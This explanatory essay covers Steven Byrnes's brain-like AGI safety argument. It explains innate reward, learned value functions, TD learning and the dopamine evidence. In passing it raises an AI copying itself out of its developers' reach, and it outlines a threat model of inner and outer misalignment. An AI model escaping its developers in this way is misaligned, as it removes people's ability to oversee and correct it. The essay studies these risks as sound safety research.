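# Learned value functions trained by innate rewards in brain-like AI

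## Innate rewards, learned values and the brain-like agent

Reinforcement learning is machine learning from reward, a number that goes up when things go well and down when they go badly. Some researchers expect future AI agents to use it roughly as the brain does, with two separate ways of telling good from bad. One would be a fixed reward function that the designers write. The other would be a value function that the agent learns from the rewards over its lifetime.

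People seem to have something like both innate rewards and learned values, and the two can disagree. Many people who know that a drug is highly addictive refuse to try it even once. The drug would trigger plenty of innate reward, but they refuse because their learned values make taking it seem like a bad idea. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, gives this example in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He adds that someone with an opioid addiction may go further and take naltrexone, which in effect edits their reward function to agree with their values.

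Byrnes and others argue that an AI agent built on this plan would choose actions using its learned values rather than its built-in reward. If they are right, a sensible reward function would influence what the agent pursues but not fully determine it.

### What reward scores and what value scores

A reward function takes in what is happening to the agent and outputs a number. In humans, according to Byrnes's series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), the number is low for pain and high for eating when hungry. Psychologists call these primary rewards; Byrnes mostly calls them innate drives. An AI's reward function could be much simpler, perhaps a line of code that counts points in a game.

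A value function is a forecast. In the definition that de Font Reaulx gives, it is a representation of expected future reward, which the agent uses to decide what to do at any given moment. The textbook version looks like this:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here s is the agent's situation, r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. E is the average over possible futures, given how the agent behaves. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. De Font Reaulx gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese. The sound is not food, but it has value once the mouse has learned that cheese follows it.

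A good value function correctly forecasts total future reward, so its outputs should not be identical to those of the reward function. A visit to the dentist, for example, hurts while it lasts but improves the outlook for the next ten years. Because the value function is a forecast, it is open to the same errors as any other forecast.

The agent's other two parts are a world-model and planning. The world-model is the agent's learned picture of how the world works, which lets it predict, for example, that a glass pushed off a table will fall. The agent plans by using this model to imagine and compare courses of action before taking any. In an actor-critic arrangement, an actor proposes actions and a critic, which is the value function, estimates how good they are.

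The learned value function scores what the agent is considering, whereas reward scores what happens. Someone who has never been to Lisbon can want to go there because of a learned estimate, based on photographs, friends' stories and earlier holidays. Being in Lisbon produces reward only once they arrive, and that reward may correct the estimate for next time. That is soon enough for a holiday, but Byrnes is concerned about plans such as an AI copying itself out of its developers' reach, where a correction after the event comes too late.

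### Byrnes's picture of the brain

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and Byrnes estimates in *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering* that it makes up more than 90 percent of the brain by volume. It starts out producing random output and becomes helpful only through learning. The Steering Subsystem, basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired. Its name comes from one of its main jobs, which is to send reward and other signals that steer the learning. A squirrel's cortex and a human's may run fairly similar learning algorithms, but they learn different things in large part because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards, say, high social status.

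Hardwired circuits can react to a sweet taste, or to a dark blob expanding overhead, which for a mouse often means a bird. They cannot react directly to debt, popularity or soy sauce, because the cortex learns these concepts and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent them. The brain therefore needs a way to translate between learned concepts and the fixed circuits.

In Byrnes's account, Thought Assessors translate thoughts into predictions of innate signals. The Thought Generator, roughly the cortex, produces a thought, such as a plan, memory or idea, and hundreds or perhaps thousands of Thought Assessors each predict one innate signal that the thought will lead to. If the thought is of biting into a ripe peach, one assessor predicts a sweet taste and another predicts salivation. Together the predictions form a kind of scorecard, which the Steering Subsystem can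 use without any concept of a peach. It combines the scorecard with its own information about pain, hunger and so on, and sends back valence, a signal that marks the thought as good or bad. The thought stays and can begin to control behaviour if its valence is high, and is replaced by another if its valence is very low.

One of the assessors predicts the valence itself, and that prediction is the learned value function. In Byrnes's account of the brain, the hardwired circuits of the Steering Subsystem can use the prediction or override it, for instance when something starts to hurt. The short statement of the thesis leaves out this override.

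Byrnes presents this picture as a personal synthesis, and researchers disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes's *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) lists connectionist modellers such as Randall O'Reilly as probably accepting the claim, and evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby as probably rejecting it, along with people who think that evolution "pretrains" the cortex. If the opponents are right, evolution may have wired some rewards directly to inborn concepts, and humans would be a weaker model for the argument. An AI that starts from random parameters would still have the translation problem, because its programmers cannot know beforehand where it will come to represent a concept.

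Byrnes also claims that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from innate reward. The 2026 revision gives several reasons. If the reward of MuZero, a 2019 game-playing program, were set to zero forever, it would make random moves forever and never start to pursue justice. In rodents, researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that orchestrate parenting and sociality, as they have for aggression. Byrnes also appeals to Hume's principle that no "ought" follows from "is" alone, arguing that a cortex that only predicted its sensory input would contain facts and no preferences. The MuZero case is good evidence that motivation needs some source of reward, but not evidence of where in the brain that source is. The rodent findings are relevant to its location, but applying them to human friendship or justice is an extrapolation,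 which Byrnes fully expects to hold.

### LeCun's design and a shared vocabulary

A 2022 engineering proposal by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, uses much the same division. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists six modules. A world model predicts future states, and an actor proposes sequences of actions. A cost module outputs a single number that measures the agent's discomfort, so lower is better, unlike with reward. The other three modules handle perception, short-term memory and configuring the system for each task.

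The cost module has two parts: a hardwired intrinsic cost, which measures immediate discomfort such as damage to the agent, and a trainable critic, which predicts future intrinsic cost. LeCun's position paper, as Byrnes quotes it in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), suggests that the intrinsic cost could include terms for low battery charge, a legged robot's drive to stand up, praise from humans, and joy in people nearby. In the same position paper, pain and pleasure belong with the intrinsic cost, while fear and elation arise when something like the critic anticipates an outcome.

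LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". That protects only the hardwired half of the cost module, because the critic is designed to keep changing. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) treats changes in the critic as the way culture, norms and other people influence the agent.

| Standard term | Byrnes | LeCun |
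|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Innate drives, in the Steering Subsystem | Intrinsic cost (sign reversed) |
| Value function, or critic | Valence Thought Assessor | Trainable critic (sign reversed) |
| World-model | Part of the Thought Generator | World model |
| Actor | Part of the Thought Generator | Actor |

The matches are approximate. Most Thought Assessors predict something other than valence and have no counterpart in a textbook agent, so Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* uses the term "multi-dimensional value function". The anatomy also differs, since LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, whereas Byrnes places the amygdala among the parts that learn.

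A larger difference is that LeCun's intrinsic cost can score states that the world model predicts as well as the present state of the world, so a hardwired module helps score plans. Dawid and LeCun say this departs from ordinary reinforcement learning because the cost function is known and the agent need not act in the real world to find out the cost of an action. The rule that reward scores only what happens is therefore looser in LeCun's design than in Byrnes's account of the brain. It is hard to say how much looser from the 2022 material, since Meta AI listed the training of the critic among the things still to be worked out.

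### Where the argument came from

The idea that evolution gave the brain built-in training signals is older than the safety argument. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a 2016 version in which evolved cost functions train different parts of the cortex to learn what an animal needs in its niche. It presents Byrnes's two subsystems as a more recent step.

In 2021, Byrnes turned the idea into a safety argument by presenting a threat model, an account of how people might come to build a dangerous AI and what would then go wrong. The AI had a learned world-model, a learned value function, a planner, and a reward function that its builders had thought little about. It could fail because the reward function missed what the designers wanted (outer misalignment) or because the value function diverged from the reward function (inner misalignment). Byrnes added the neuroscience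 in a fifteen-part series in 2022 and has revised the series since. The 2026 version gives new prominence to "reward function design" as a research programme.

Byrnes has also applied the analysis to other people's proposals, and *We need a field of Reward Function Design* lists critiques of the neuroscience writer Jeff Hawkins, LeCun, and the reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton. *Human preferences as RL critic values*, by a different author, similarly argues that a critic system may largely govern human behaviour. It draws the more hopeful lesson that a separate critic might give designers a simple place to read and directly edit an agent's values.

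This discussion concerns a hypothetical technology called "brain-like AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with the full breadth of human intellectual ability, and Byrnes calls it brain-like if it uses principles of learning and cognition similar to the brain's. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* describes the brain's method as a "yet-to-be-invented" variation on model-based reinforcement learning, which uses a world-model to plan. Byrnes's rough guess is that brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away, though it could be more or less.

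A brain-like AI need not have human-like motives, because programmers could write any reward function into its source code. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes expects them to include a curiosity drive, because an agent that starts out knowing nothing probably needs one in order to learn. But nobody knows how to write down human social instincts, whereas a drive to increase a company's bank balance is easy to write. Byrnes cites high-functioning sociopaths as evidence that intelligence does not require social instincts.

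### Two analogies with evolution

Evolution comes up constantly in arguments about AI goals, and it plays two different roles there.

One analogy for building AGI treats evolution as the training process that produced a whole agent. Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) breaks this analogy into three claims. First, an outer process, such as the gradual automatic adjustment of a neural network, searches for an inner algorithm. Second, the search, rather than the engineers, designs this algorithm, so the engineers do not understand it. Third, the inner algorithm is itself the AGI and can work without further search, just as a person can answer a question without further natural selection. On this analogy, training produces the entire brain, including its learning rules and reward circuits.

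In the analogy that Byrnes prefers, the human genome corresponds to the repository of code for training and running an agent, a lifetime of learning to the training run, and the adult to the trained agent. Engineers take over the role of evolution and write the reward function, and the agent learns its values by training under it.

Byrnes's case for this second path is partly historical, since people, not automated searches, invented the familiar learning algorithms. Automated search also suits programs that take little compute to run and are too intricate to write by hand, such as image classifiers, whereas learning algorithms take a lot of compute and rest on a few simple principles. Byrnes concedes that the language model GPT-3 is an exception, because it does a sort of learning inside its own layers and an automated search produced that ability. But Byrnes judged it the wrong type of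 learning to reach AGI by itself. Even if that forecast turns out wrong, the two analogies would remain distinct.

If evolution is the trainer, contraception looks like a plain failure of training, because natural selection favoured genes that spread and people found a way to have sex without spreading them. If the genome is source code, nothing need have gone wrong, because people still get the innate reward for sex. Refusing an addictive drug is nearly the reverse case. It may improve a person's chances of reproducing, but it means turning down something that the innate reward function would score very highly. Byrnes's argument about learned values is about this second kind of conflict, between a person's goals and the reward function in the genome.

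## How an innate reward trains a learned value function

A newborn likes sugar but has no interest in the cupboard where its parents keep the biscuits. A few years later, the child heads straight for that cupboard. The child's innate reward function need not have changed. The cupboard has gained value because opening it often led to something sweet.

Temporal difference (TD) learning is the standard mathematical account of how this happens. Byrnes's account of the brain is a variant of it.

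### The temporal difference error

TD learning grew out of experiments on animals. In one, Leon Kamin trained rats until they fully expected an outcome after a cue, then added a second cue alongside the first. The rats did not learn to respond to the second cue, although the same outcome followed it. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how this result, known as blocking, cemented the idea that animals learn from the gap between what they predict and what they get.

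In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto turned this idea into an algorithm that works moment by moment. It computes an error at each step and uses the error to correct the value function:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here s is the situation the agent was in a moment ago, s′ is the one it is in now, and r is the reward it received in moving between them. V(s) and V(s′) are the current value estimates for the two situations, and γ is the discount factor, as before. The TD error δ is positive if things are going better than V(s) implied and negative if they are going worse. The second line moves V(s) part of the way towards the better-informed estimate, r + γV(s′), and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far.

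Suppose a child enters the kitchen, opens the cupboard, picks up a biscuit, and then gets a reward of 1 from its sweet taste. All the value estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The child updates the estimates in the order the steps occur.

| | Enter kitchen | Open cupboard | Pick up biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one pass | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
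| After two passes | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After three passes | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

On the first pass only the last step changes, because only the last step comes right before a reward. On the second pass, opening the cupboard leads to a step that now has a value of 0.5, so its own estimate rises by half of that. The kitchen has to wait for the third pass. By then the cupboard stands at 0.25, and half the difference gives the kitchen 0.125. With enough repetitions all three values approach 1. (With a discount factor of 0.9 they would approach 0.81, 0.9 and 1.)

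Entering the kitchen never produces any reward in this example. Its value comes entirely from another estimate, which came partly from a third. Learning from estimates makes TD learning efficient, since the agent can learn from a step without waiting for the final outcome. But a mistake in one estimate can also spread to the estimates for earlier steps.

Value moves back only one step per pass, which looks like a serious problem if the brain works this way. People plan holidays a month ahead, but Byrnes calculates that if each step lasted 0.3 seconds, someone would need to go on about ten million holidays before the value reached the moment of booking.

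Byrnes's answer is that value attaches to concepts, which can stay active for a long time. The thought "I'm getting lunch" is in a person's mind on the bus to the restaurant and still there when they bite into the sandwich. In the biscuit example, suppose all the value belongs to the thought "I'm getting a biscuit", which is active at all three steps. The first pass raises its value to 0.5, so on the second pass the estimate is already 0.5 when the child walks into the kitchen. After three passes, all three steps have a value of 0.875. Learning is much faster, but it depends on which concepts happen to be active when the reward comes, so the credit can go to the wrong one.

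### Overriding the prediction or letting it stand

Byrnes builds his model of the brain's learned value function from a simpler part, the short-term predictor, which he describes in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor*. This is a learning circuit that can draw on signals from all over the brain. It learns to predict one particular innate signal a fraction of a second ahead.

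For example, an animal benefits from starting to produce digestive enzymes shortly before it eats. The predictor suggests an amount, and most of the time the hardwired circuitry has the body produce that amount. Byrnes calls this "defer-to-predictor mode". But if the animal is already eating and has too few enzymes, the circuitry switches to override mode and triggers more production, regardless of the predictor's output. It also overrides the predictor if production has gone on for a long time and no food has arrived.

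The signal that goes to the body also goes back to the predictor, as the correct answer for a moment ago. During an override this answer is ground truth. Otherwise it is just the predictor's own latest output. With R for the level that an override imposes, the error in the two modes is:

Override: δ = R − V(s)

Defer to predictor: δ = V(s′) − V(s)

If nothing changes while the circuitry is deferring to the predictor, V(s′) equals V(s), and the predictor learns nothing, even if its output is wrong. If something changes, perhaps because the animal has just smelled food, the new output becomes the training target for the old one. Over time the predictor learns to output its best estimate of the next override, even if that override is ten minutes away.

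Byrnes applies the same scheme to valence, with the learned value function as the predictor and pleasure or pain as the overrides. He expects the real mechanism to be more like an adjustable weighted average than a two-position switch.

A textbook value function estimates the sum of all future rewards, whereas this one estimates only the next override. The two estimates are the same in the biscuit example, where there is only one reward, and in the Go program AlphaGo, whose reward is +1 or −1 at the end of a game and zero before that. They differ when rewards keep arriving over time. Byrnes points out that a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds does not seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20, as we might expect if the brain added up rewards. This is fairly weak evidence against a sum, since summing a more complicated reward function could produce the same result, and Byrnes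 doesn't think the distinction matters much.

Byrnes argues that an agent that estimates only the next override need not be short-sighted, because people can think about tomorrow explicitly. Suppose that eating a jelly bean now would lead a monster to bite off a person's arm tomorrow. If the person thinks about this before eating it, the monster is part of the thought that the predictor evaluates, and the thought seems bad.

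Byrnes also uses the scheme to explain a story from the psychiatrist David Burns. As a schoolboy with a fear of heights, Burns climbed a 12-foot ladder on the school stage, and a teacher told him to stay at the top until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then the fear suddenly disappeared. According to Byrnes, the fear predictors kept producing the same strong signal during that time and learned nothing, because the brainstem was following their output and the situation never changed. Eventually a hardwired circuit shut down the fear response, and that override supplied the error that retrained the predictors.

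The story fits the model well, but Byrnes picked it for that reason. Byrnes has reasoned through the circuit's behaviour but has not simulated it.

### From a first taste to a plan

In Byrnes's main worked example, someone bites into a kind of cake they have never had before. Their valence predictor can base its prediction only on whatever it has learned about cakes in general. But the brainstem has its own taste circuitry, which *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* locates in the gustatory nucleus of the medulla, separate from the taste areas of the cortex. Hardwired circuits detect that the food is sweet and the body is hungry, override the prediction and set the valence high.

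Meanwhile the cortex is forming a concept of this cake, including how it looks and what people call it. That concept is active when the valence jumps, so the update raises the value of thoughts that contain it. The sweetness predictor makes a similar update, so the concept now raises its prediction that something sweet is coming.

Later, the person is at home with no cake in sight and thinks of getting some more. The brainstem has no direct evidence about this idea, because nothing sweet is in the mouth and the brainstem has no concept of a bakery. But the idea includes the concept of the cake, so the valence predictor rates it highly. The Steering Subsystem uses that guess unchanged, and the thought stays in mind. The person then works out which shop sells the cake and how to get there. Thoughts about the journey also have high valence as long as they involve going to get that cake, which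 keeps the person moving through a trip that is not much fun in itself. Once they take a bite, another override can correct the estimate if the cake is worse than they remembered.

So an innate liking for sweet things has led to a desire for a particular cake, and then to a trip to a particular shop, without any change to the innate reward function. A single bite may be enough to start this, because the concept of the cake links the bite directly to the later plan.

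Real trains of thought can be interrupted. Byrnes imagines doing maths homework and considering whether to take the square root of both sides of an equation, when an alarm goes off for an appointment. If the appointment is unpleasant, plain TD learning would reduce the value of taking the square root simply because a bad thought came next. Byrnes therefore thinks that the brain briefly sets the learning rate to zero when something interrupts a thought. The proposed mechanism is a pause in the firing of certain cells in the striatum. Stopping learning in this way would also explain how people can leave a plan half finished and return to it later with their motivation intact.

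### Why one predictor is not enough

A single number for overall value isn't enough to prepare the body for what is coming, because someone about to eat needs saliva and someone about to meet a lion needs a fast heartbeat. The scorecard in Byrnes's model therefore has dozens to hundreds of entries for things like arm pain, goosebumps and the release of the stress hormone cortisol, each trained by its own signal.

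This would explain why people have so little direct control over these reactions. Most people can't cry on command the way they can wiggle a thumb, but they may manage it by imagining kittens shivering in the cold rain. In Byrnes's account, the crying predictor has learned to respond to such concepts, and people can trigger it deliberately only by thinking of them.

Separate predictors also help when the body's needs change. In one experiment that Byrnes cites, rats learned that a cue came before a squirt of disgustingly salty water. When the researchers made the rats short of salt, they were suddenly eager to get to the cue, although they had never yet found the salty water pleasant. A predictor of overall value should still have rated the cue low, since the cue had only ever come before something unpleasant. But a predictor of saltiness would correctly predict salt, and hardwired circuits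 could combine that prediction with the body's new need to override the low rating.

The predictors can also affect the reward itself. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience researcher writing in Asterisk, uses Byrnes's theory of laughter as an example. The theory holds that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is otherwise safe, as in a play fight. Researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats. In this theory, the predictors learn to pick out more abstract kinds of danger and safety as children grow up, and people start laughing at jokes. Byrnes adds that a person alone in bed can laugh at a funny memory. Laughing is pleasant, so this is an override that raises valence, even though nothing outside the person's head caused it. In this model, even "ground truth" can therefore depend on what someone is thinking, unlike the score in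 a video game.

### What dopamine neurons do

The best evidence that brains do something like TD learning comes from dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published the classic paper in 1997, using recordings from macaque monkeys. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, between 55 and 80 percent of the dopamine neurons fired more when a reward came unexpectedly, or when a cue that predicted reward appeared. These neurons did not change their firing when a fully expected reward arrived, and they fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive.

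This is close to what δ does in the formula. Once a child has fully learned the biscuit routine, the sweet taste is worth 1 and the estimate just before it is also 1, so the error is zero. If the biscuit has no taste, the error is −1. The only positive error left comes at the beginning, when the child unexpectedly finds itself in the kitchen.

Later experiments manipulated dopamine neurons directly. Steinberg and colleagues repeated Kamin's blocking experiment in rats, but used light to activate dopamine neurons they had made light-sensitive. This time the rats learned about the second cue, as expected if dopamine supplies the missing prediction error. Other researchers found that inhibiting dopamine neurons had the effect of a negative prediction error.

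The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* describes more recent evidence, from mice, about where the subtraction happens. Naoshige Uchida's team at Harvard posted the results in October 2025. They found that dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, part of the midbrain, calculate the error from signals sent by one type of neuron in the striatum. This fits Byrnes's model, in which the valence predictor is in the striatum and dopamine neurons send the training signal back to it.

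The match with the formula is far from perfect, though. Dopamine neurons that connect to different regions behave differently, and many do not seem to signal reward prediction errors. The error signal is clearest in the pathway from the ventral tegmental area to the ventral striatum. Even there, a 2013 study found that dopamine ramps up as an animal approaches a reward that it fully expects, when the error should be zero. Theorists can reproduce the ramps in a TD model by assuming that value rises more and more steeply close to the goal.

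*Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* (August 2026) compared animals' behavior after different outcomes with their dopamine signals in several regions. When an expected reward was left out, with or without an unpleasant puff of air, the animals licked much less in anticipation on the next trials. So the outcomes mattered to the animals, but the dopamine signals only partly reflected reward prediction error.

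*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports three experiments in which researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats were learning which events followed which cues. The cues did not become valuable in themselves, though they should have if dopamine adds value to whatever came before it. Instead, the rats learned to associate the cues with the events that followed, including events that had no value. Dopamine may therefore help to train the world-model as well as the value function, in which case a burst of dopamine does not measure δ alone.

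### Learning backwards from the reward

In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed that dopamine doesn't signal a TD error. Their rival model, which The Transmitter describes as a causal learning model, is called adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR). While a TD learner sees a cue and predicts what will follow, an ANCCR learner waits until something important happens and then checks what came before it.

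Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, illustrate the difference with a cue that comes before every reward but leads to a reward only 10 percent of the time. Looking forward from the cue, the association is weak, at 10 percent. Looking back from the reward, it is perfect. The model stores the backward association and works out the forward prediction when needed, using Bayes' rule:

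P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

The first factor on the right is the memory of how often the cue came before a reward. The rest is how common rewards are relative to cues. In this model, dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, tested the two approaches by giving mice extra rewards. The mice first spent five days learning that an odour predicted a reward. For the next five days, one group also received unannounced rewards, and another received extra rewards announced by a different cue. The unannounced rewards reduced both the dopamine response to the original odour and the licking in anticipation of its reward, while the announced rewards affected neither.

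Qian and colleagues found that ANCCR could not explain this pattern, while a TD model could if it suitably represented the time between trials. The error when a cue appears depends on the value just before and just after it. If the time between trials has itself become valuable, the cue is less of an improvement, so the error is smaller. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary in the same issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, interpreted the experiment as reaffirming the TD account, provided that the errors are relative to what the animal believes about the task.

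The TD model's success here depends on the choice of representation, which gives theorists some freedom to make it fit the data. Licking may also reflect more than learned value. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, from March 2026, models the same kind of experiment and argues that a burst of dopamine at the cue directly promotes the response, in addition to its role in learning. If so, an animal that licks less has not necessarily learned a lower value.

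Two papers from early 2026 report contrary evidence. Both come from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, which also developed ANCCR. In the first, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a short tone. One group waited 60 seconds between trials and had 50 trials a day, while the other waited 600 seconds and had 6.

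| Average trials needed | 60 seconds apart | 600 seconds apart |
|---|---|---|
| Before dopamine responded to the tone | 36 | 3.6 |
| Before mice licked in anticipation | 94 | 8.8 |

Mice with a tenth of the practice learned in about the same total time. Spacings of 30 and 300 seconds also gave a similar tenfold difference, and mice that received shocks three times as far apart needed a third as many to learn to freeze.

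TD learning does not predict this. The modeller chooses the learning rate α and could make it proportional to the time between rewards, but only after seeing the result. In the retrospective model, this proportionality follows from learning at the time of each reward. If an AI designer borrowed this rule from the brain, rewarding an agent ten times as often would not necessarily make it learn faster.

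The second paper is about unlearning. In the simple TD formula, if a cue stops leading to reward, the error is negative every time and the value shrinks towards zero. The animal should then take as long to relearn the association as it took to learn it. Real animals usually relearn much faster, so the original memory must have survived. Theorists often explain this by adding hidden contexts to the model, so that the animal learns "this is a period without rewards" and keeps its old values for later.

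Jeong and colleagues taught mice that each of two tones led to sugar water half the time. They then played tone A without any reward until the mice stopped responding to it. Mice that heard only tone A during this phase relearned it within a few trials when the rewards returned. Other mice also heard tone B during this phase, still followed by sugar water half the time. These mice relearned tone A about as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40 percent never relearned it.

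According to the retrospective model, the mice lost the memory of tone A because they received rewards that tone A had not preceded. Two further experiments support this. When the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons for five seconds after those rewards, the memory survived. When they gave the tone B rewards in separate sessions, more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to tone A, the memory was still lost. A hidden-context model has difficulty explaining the second result, because under that model the mice should already have stored the old association safely by then.

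It is also a problem for Byrnes's explanation of the ladder. Jeong and colleagues argue that exposure therapy suppresses a fear without erasing the memory behind it, whereas in Byrnes's explanation a single override retrains the fear predictors themselves. Burns reports that his fear never came back, but one person's recovery isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

Under both theories, rewards train a prediction that guides behaviour before the next reward arrives, so the dispute matters mainly for how learned values change. If the retrospective model is right, a brain-like agent might stop acting on a desire after repeated disappointments but still have it stored, so the desire could return. Byrnes's model raises a separate problem, because an agent's beliefs may keep it from ever having the experiences that would correct its values.

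### Do brains represent value at all?

A sceptic might even doubt that the brain stores any estimate of value. Policy-gradient methods train an agent by directly adjusting how likely it is to take each action, so the agent can act without looking up how good the action is. Some critics of value-based models have suggested that psychologists use these methods to describe behaviour instead.

Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that a policy-gradient agent still needs value to learn, though not to act, because something has to determine which tendencies to strengthen. They trace this need to the goal that reinforcement learning sets for the agent, which is the same for every algorithm.

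Fox and Loewenstein question the standard assumptions behind that goal. Textbook models usually assume that the agent is indifferent to risk, can see everything relevant about its situation, and discounts the future at a constant rate. Animals in natural settings probably violate all three assumptions, and the two argue that the notion of value itself needs rethinking when they do.

Byrnes already departs from some textbook assumptions about value functions. He holds that valence in the brain depends on what the animal is thinking, and that the predictor forecasts the next override instead of a discounted sum. The safety argument needs only a learned evaluation that affects whether the agent goes through with a plan. If the brain learned only tendencies to act, and nothing that rated an imagined plan, people would be a much poorer example of the kind of agent Byrnes has in mind.

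### How much of the anatomy is established

Studies across tasks and species have replicated the finding that many dopamine neurons produce something like a reward prediction error. Neuroscientists also generally agree that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain specialised circuits for innate behaviour, and that loops connect the cortex, the basal ganglia (which include the striatum) and the thalamus. Byrnes's model uses all of these findings but goes well beyond them.

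The speculative part is the array of predictors, each with its own loop to a matching hardwired circuit. Byrnes assigns most of the striatum and some neighbouring areas to the valence guess and a few similar functions. The predictors for bodily reactions would be in parts of the amygdala, the lateral septum and the shell of the nucleus accumbens. If Byrnes is right, the central amygdala should contain dozens of tiny regions whose connections the genome fixes. One small group of neurons might produce goosebumps in everybody, while each person learns different triggers for them.

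A few findings suggest this. Researchers have found two groups of amygdala neurons that are distinct from the embryo onward, respond in different circumstances, and connect to different targets. Another study examined dopamine neurons that fire when something unpleasant happens, and Byrnes expects to find predictors of bodily reactions in four of the five regions they supply. Byrnes says he has no conclusive evidence. In 2024 he substantially rewrote his account of the anatomy after deciding that much of the 2022 version was wrong. He dropped one piece of evidence after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw pointed out that it had a different explanation.

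In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes accepts that his model resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory from the 1960s and 1970s in which evolution added a mammalian layer and then a rational one on top of a reptilian brain. He rejects that evolutionary account because the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems half a billion years ago. Both have grown more elaborate since.

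Marblestone, who commented on drafts of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, adds some support from other fields. A 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of its cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if those regions needed detailed, species-specific evolved instructions, while the cortex needed only a general learning algorithm. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and motivate the animal to seek company.

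The fruit fly is the best example in Asterisk of many separate training signals. It has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, a centre for learned associations. Young songbirds show how a learned standard can produce reward. As they practise, their dopamine neurons respond to whether a note comes closer to the song they remember from an older bird. The signal is weaker when they sing to a potential mate, so the effect of a mistake depends on the situation. Marblestone interprets the comparison with the remembered song as something like a Thought Assessor.

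These findings make the general design more plausible, but most of them could also fit other theories. None of them shows a hardwired circuit switching between overriding a predictor and deferring to it. Marblestone says the details of the theory are far from validated, and expects that testing it properly would take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

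## What decides when the agent chooses a plan

Byrnes's safety argument needs very little of this anatomy. It applies to any agent that plans ahead and scores its plans with something it has learned. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent has to judge a plan before any reward from that plan arrives.
2. What judges the plan is the learned value function as it stands at that moment.
3. The output of that function need not equal the reward that the plan would actually bring.
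4. The agent may know about the difference, and knowing does not by itself remove it.

Together they imply that an agent can turn down a plan it correctly expects to bring more reward, or carry out one it correctly expects to bring less.

The agent judges a plan before carrying it out, as with the trip to Lisbon. In Byrnes's model, a thought can itself trigger some innate reward, as when someone laughs at a memory, so daydreaming about Lisbon may be pleasant. But that reward is for the daydream, and it comes whether or not the holiday turns out well.

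Value and reward can differ because the agent may never have tried anything like the plan, so no reward has corrected its estimate. Even after perfect training, Byrnes's value function would not always equal the sum of future rewards, because it forecasts only the next override.

The serious disagreements are about whether the learned value function alone determines how an agent evaluates a plan, and whether the agent can keep misjudging a plan after it has worked out how much reward the plan would bring.

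### Knowing about a reward without wanting it

Byrnes uses cocaine to show that knowledge can leave value unchanged. He has never taken it but is confident that it would give him very intense feelings. Yet when he imagines taking it, he feels nothing much either way. In his terms, the world-model forecasts the drug's effects well, but the Thought Assessors hardly respond to the thought. Reading neuroscience papers about cocaine does not change this response. Taking cocaine does, and can lead to addiction, because the reward arrives while the thought of the drug is active.

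Suppose an agent is choosing between a drug and a walk. Its world-model forecasts 10 units of reward from the drug and 2 from the walk. Its value function has learned from many walks and no drugs, so it gives the drug 0 and the walk 2. The agent chooses by value rather than forecast reward, so it goes for a walk. The TD formula will not fix this, because the error δ depends only on value estimates and rewards the agent has received, not on rewards it has only read about.

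One objection is that everyone who uses cocaine had a first time, so hearsay does sometimes lead people to try it. Byrnes's model can explain this. A person may be curious, or want to impress friends or feel good, and the thought "I'll take this and feel good" contains something they already value. What people know about a drug can also lead them to refuse it, if they already dislike the thought of addiction.

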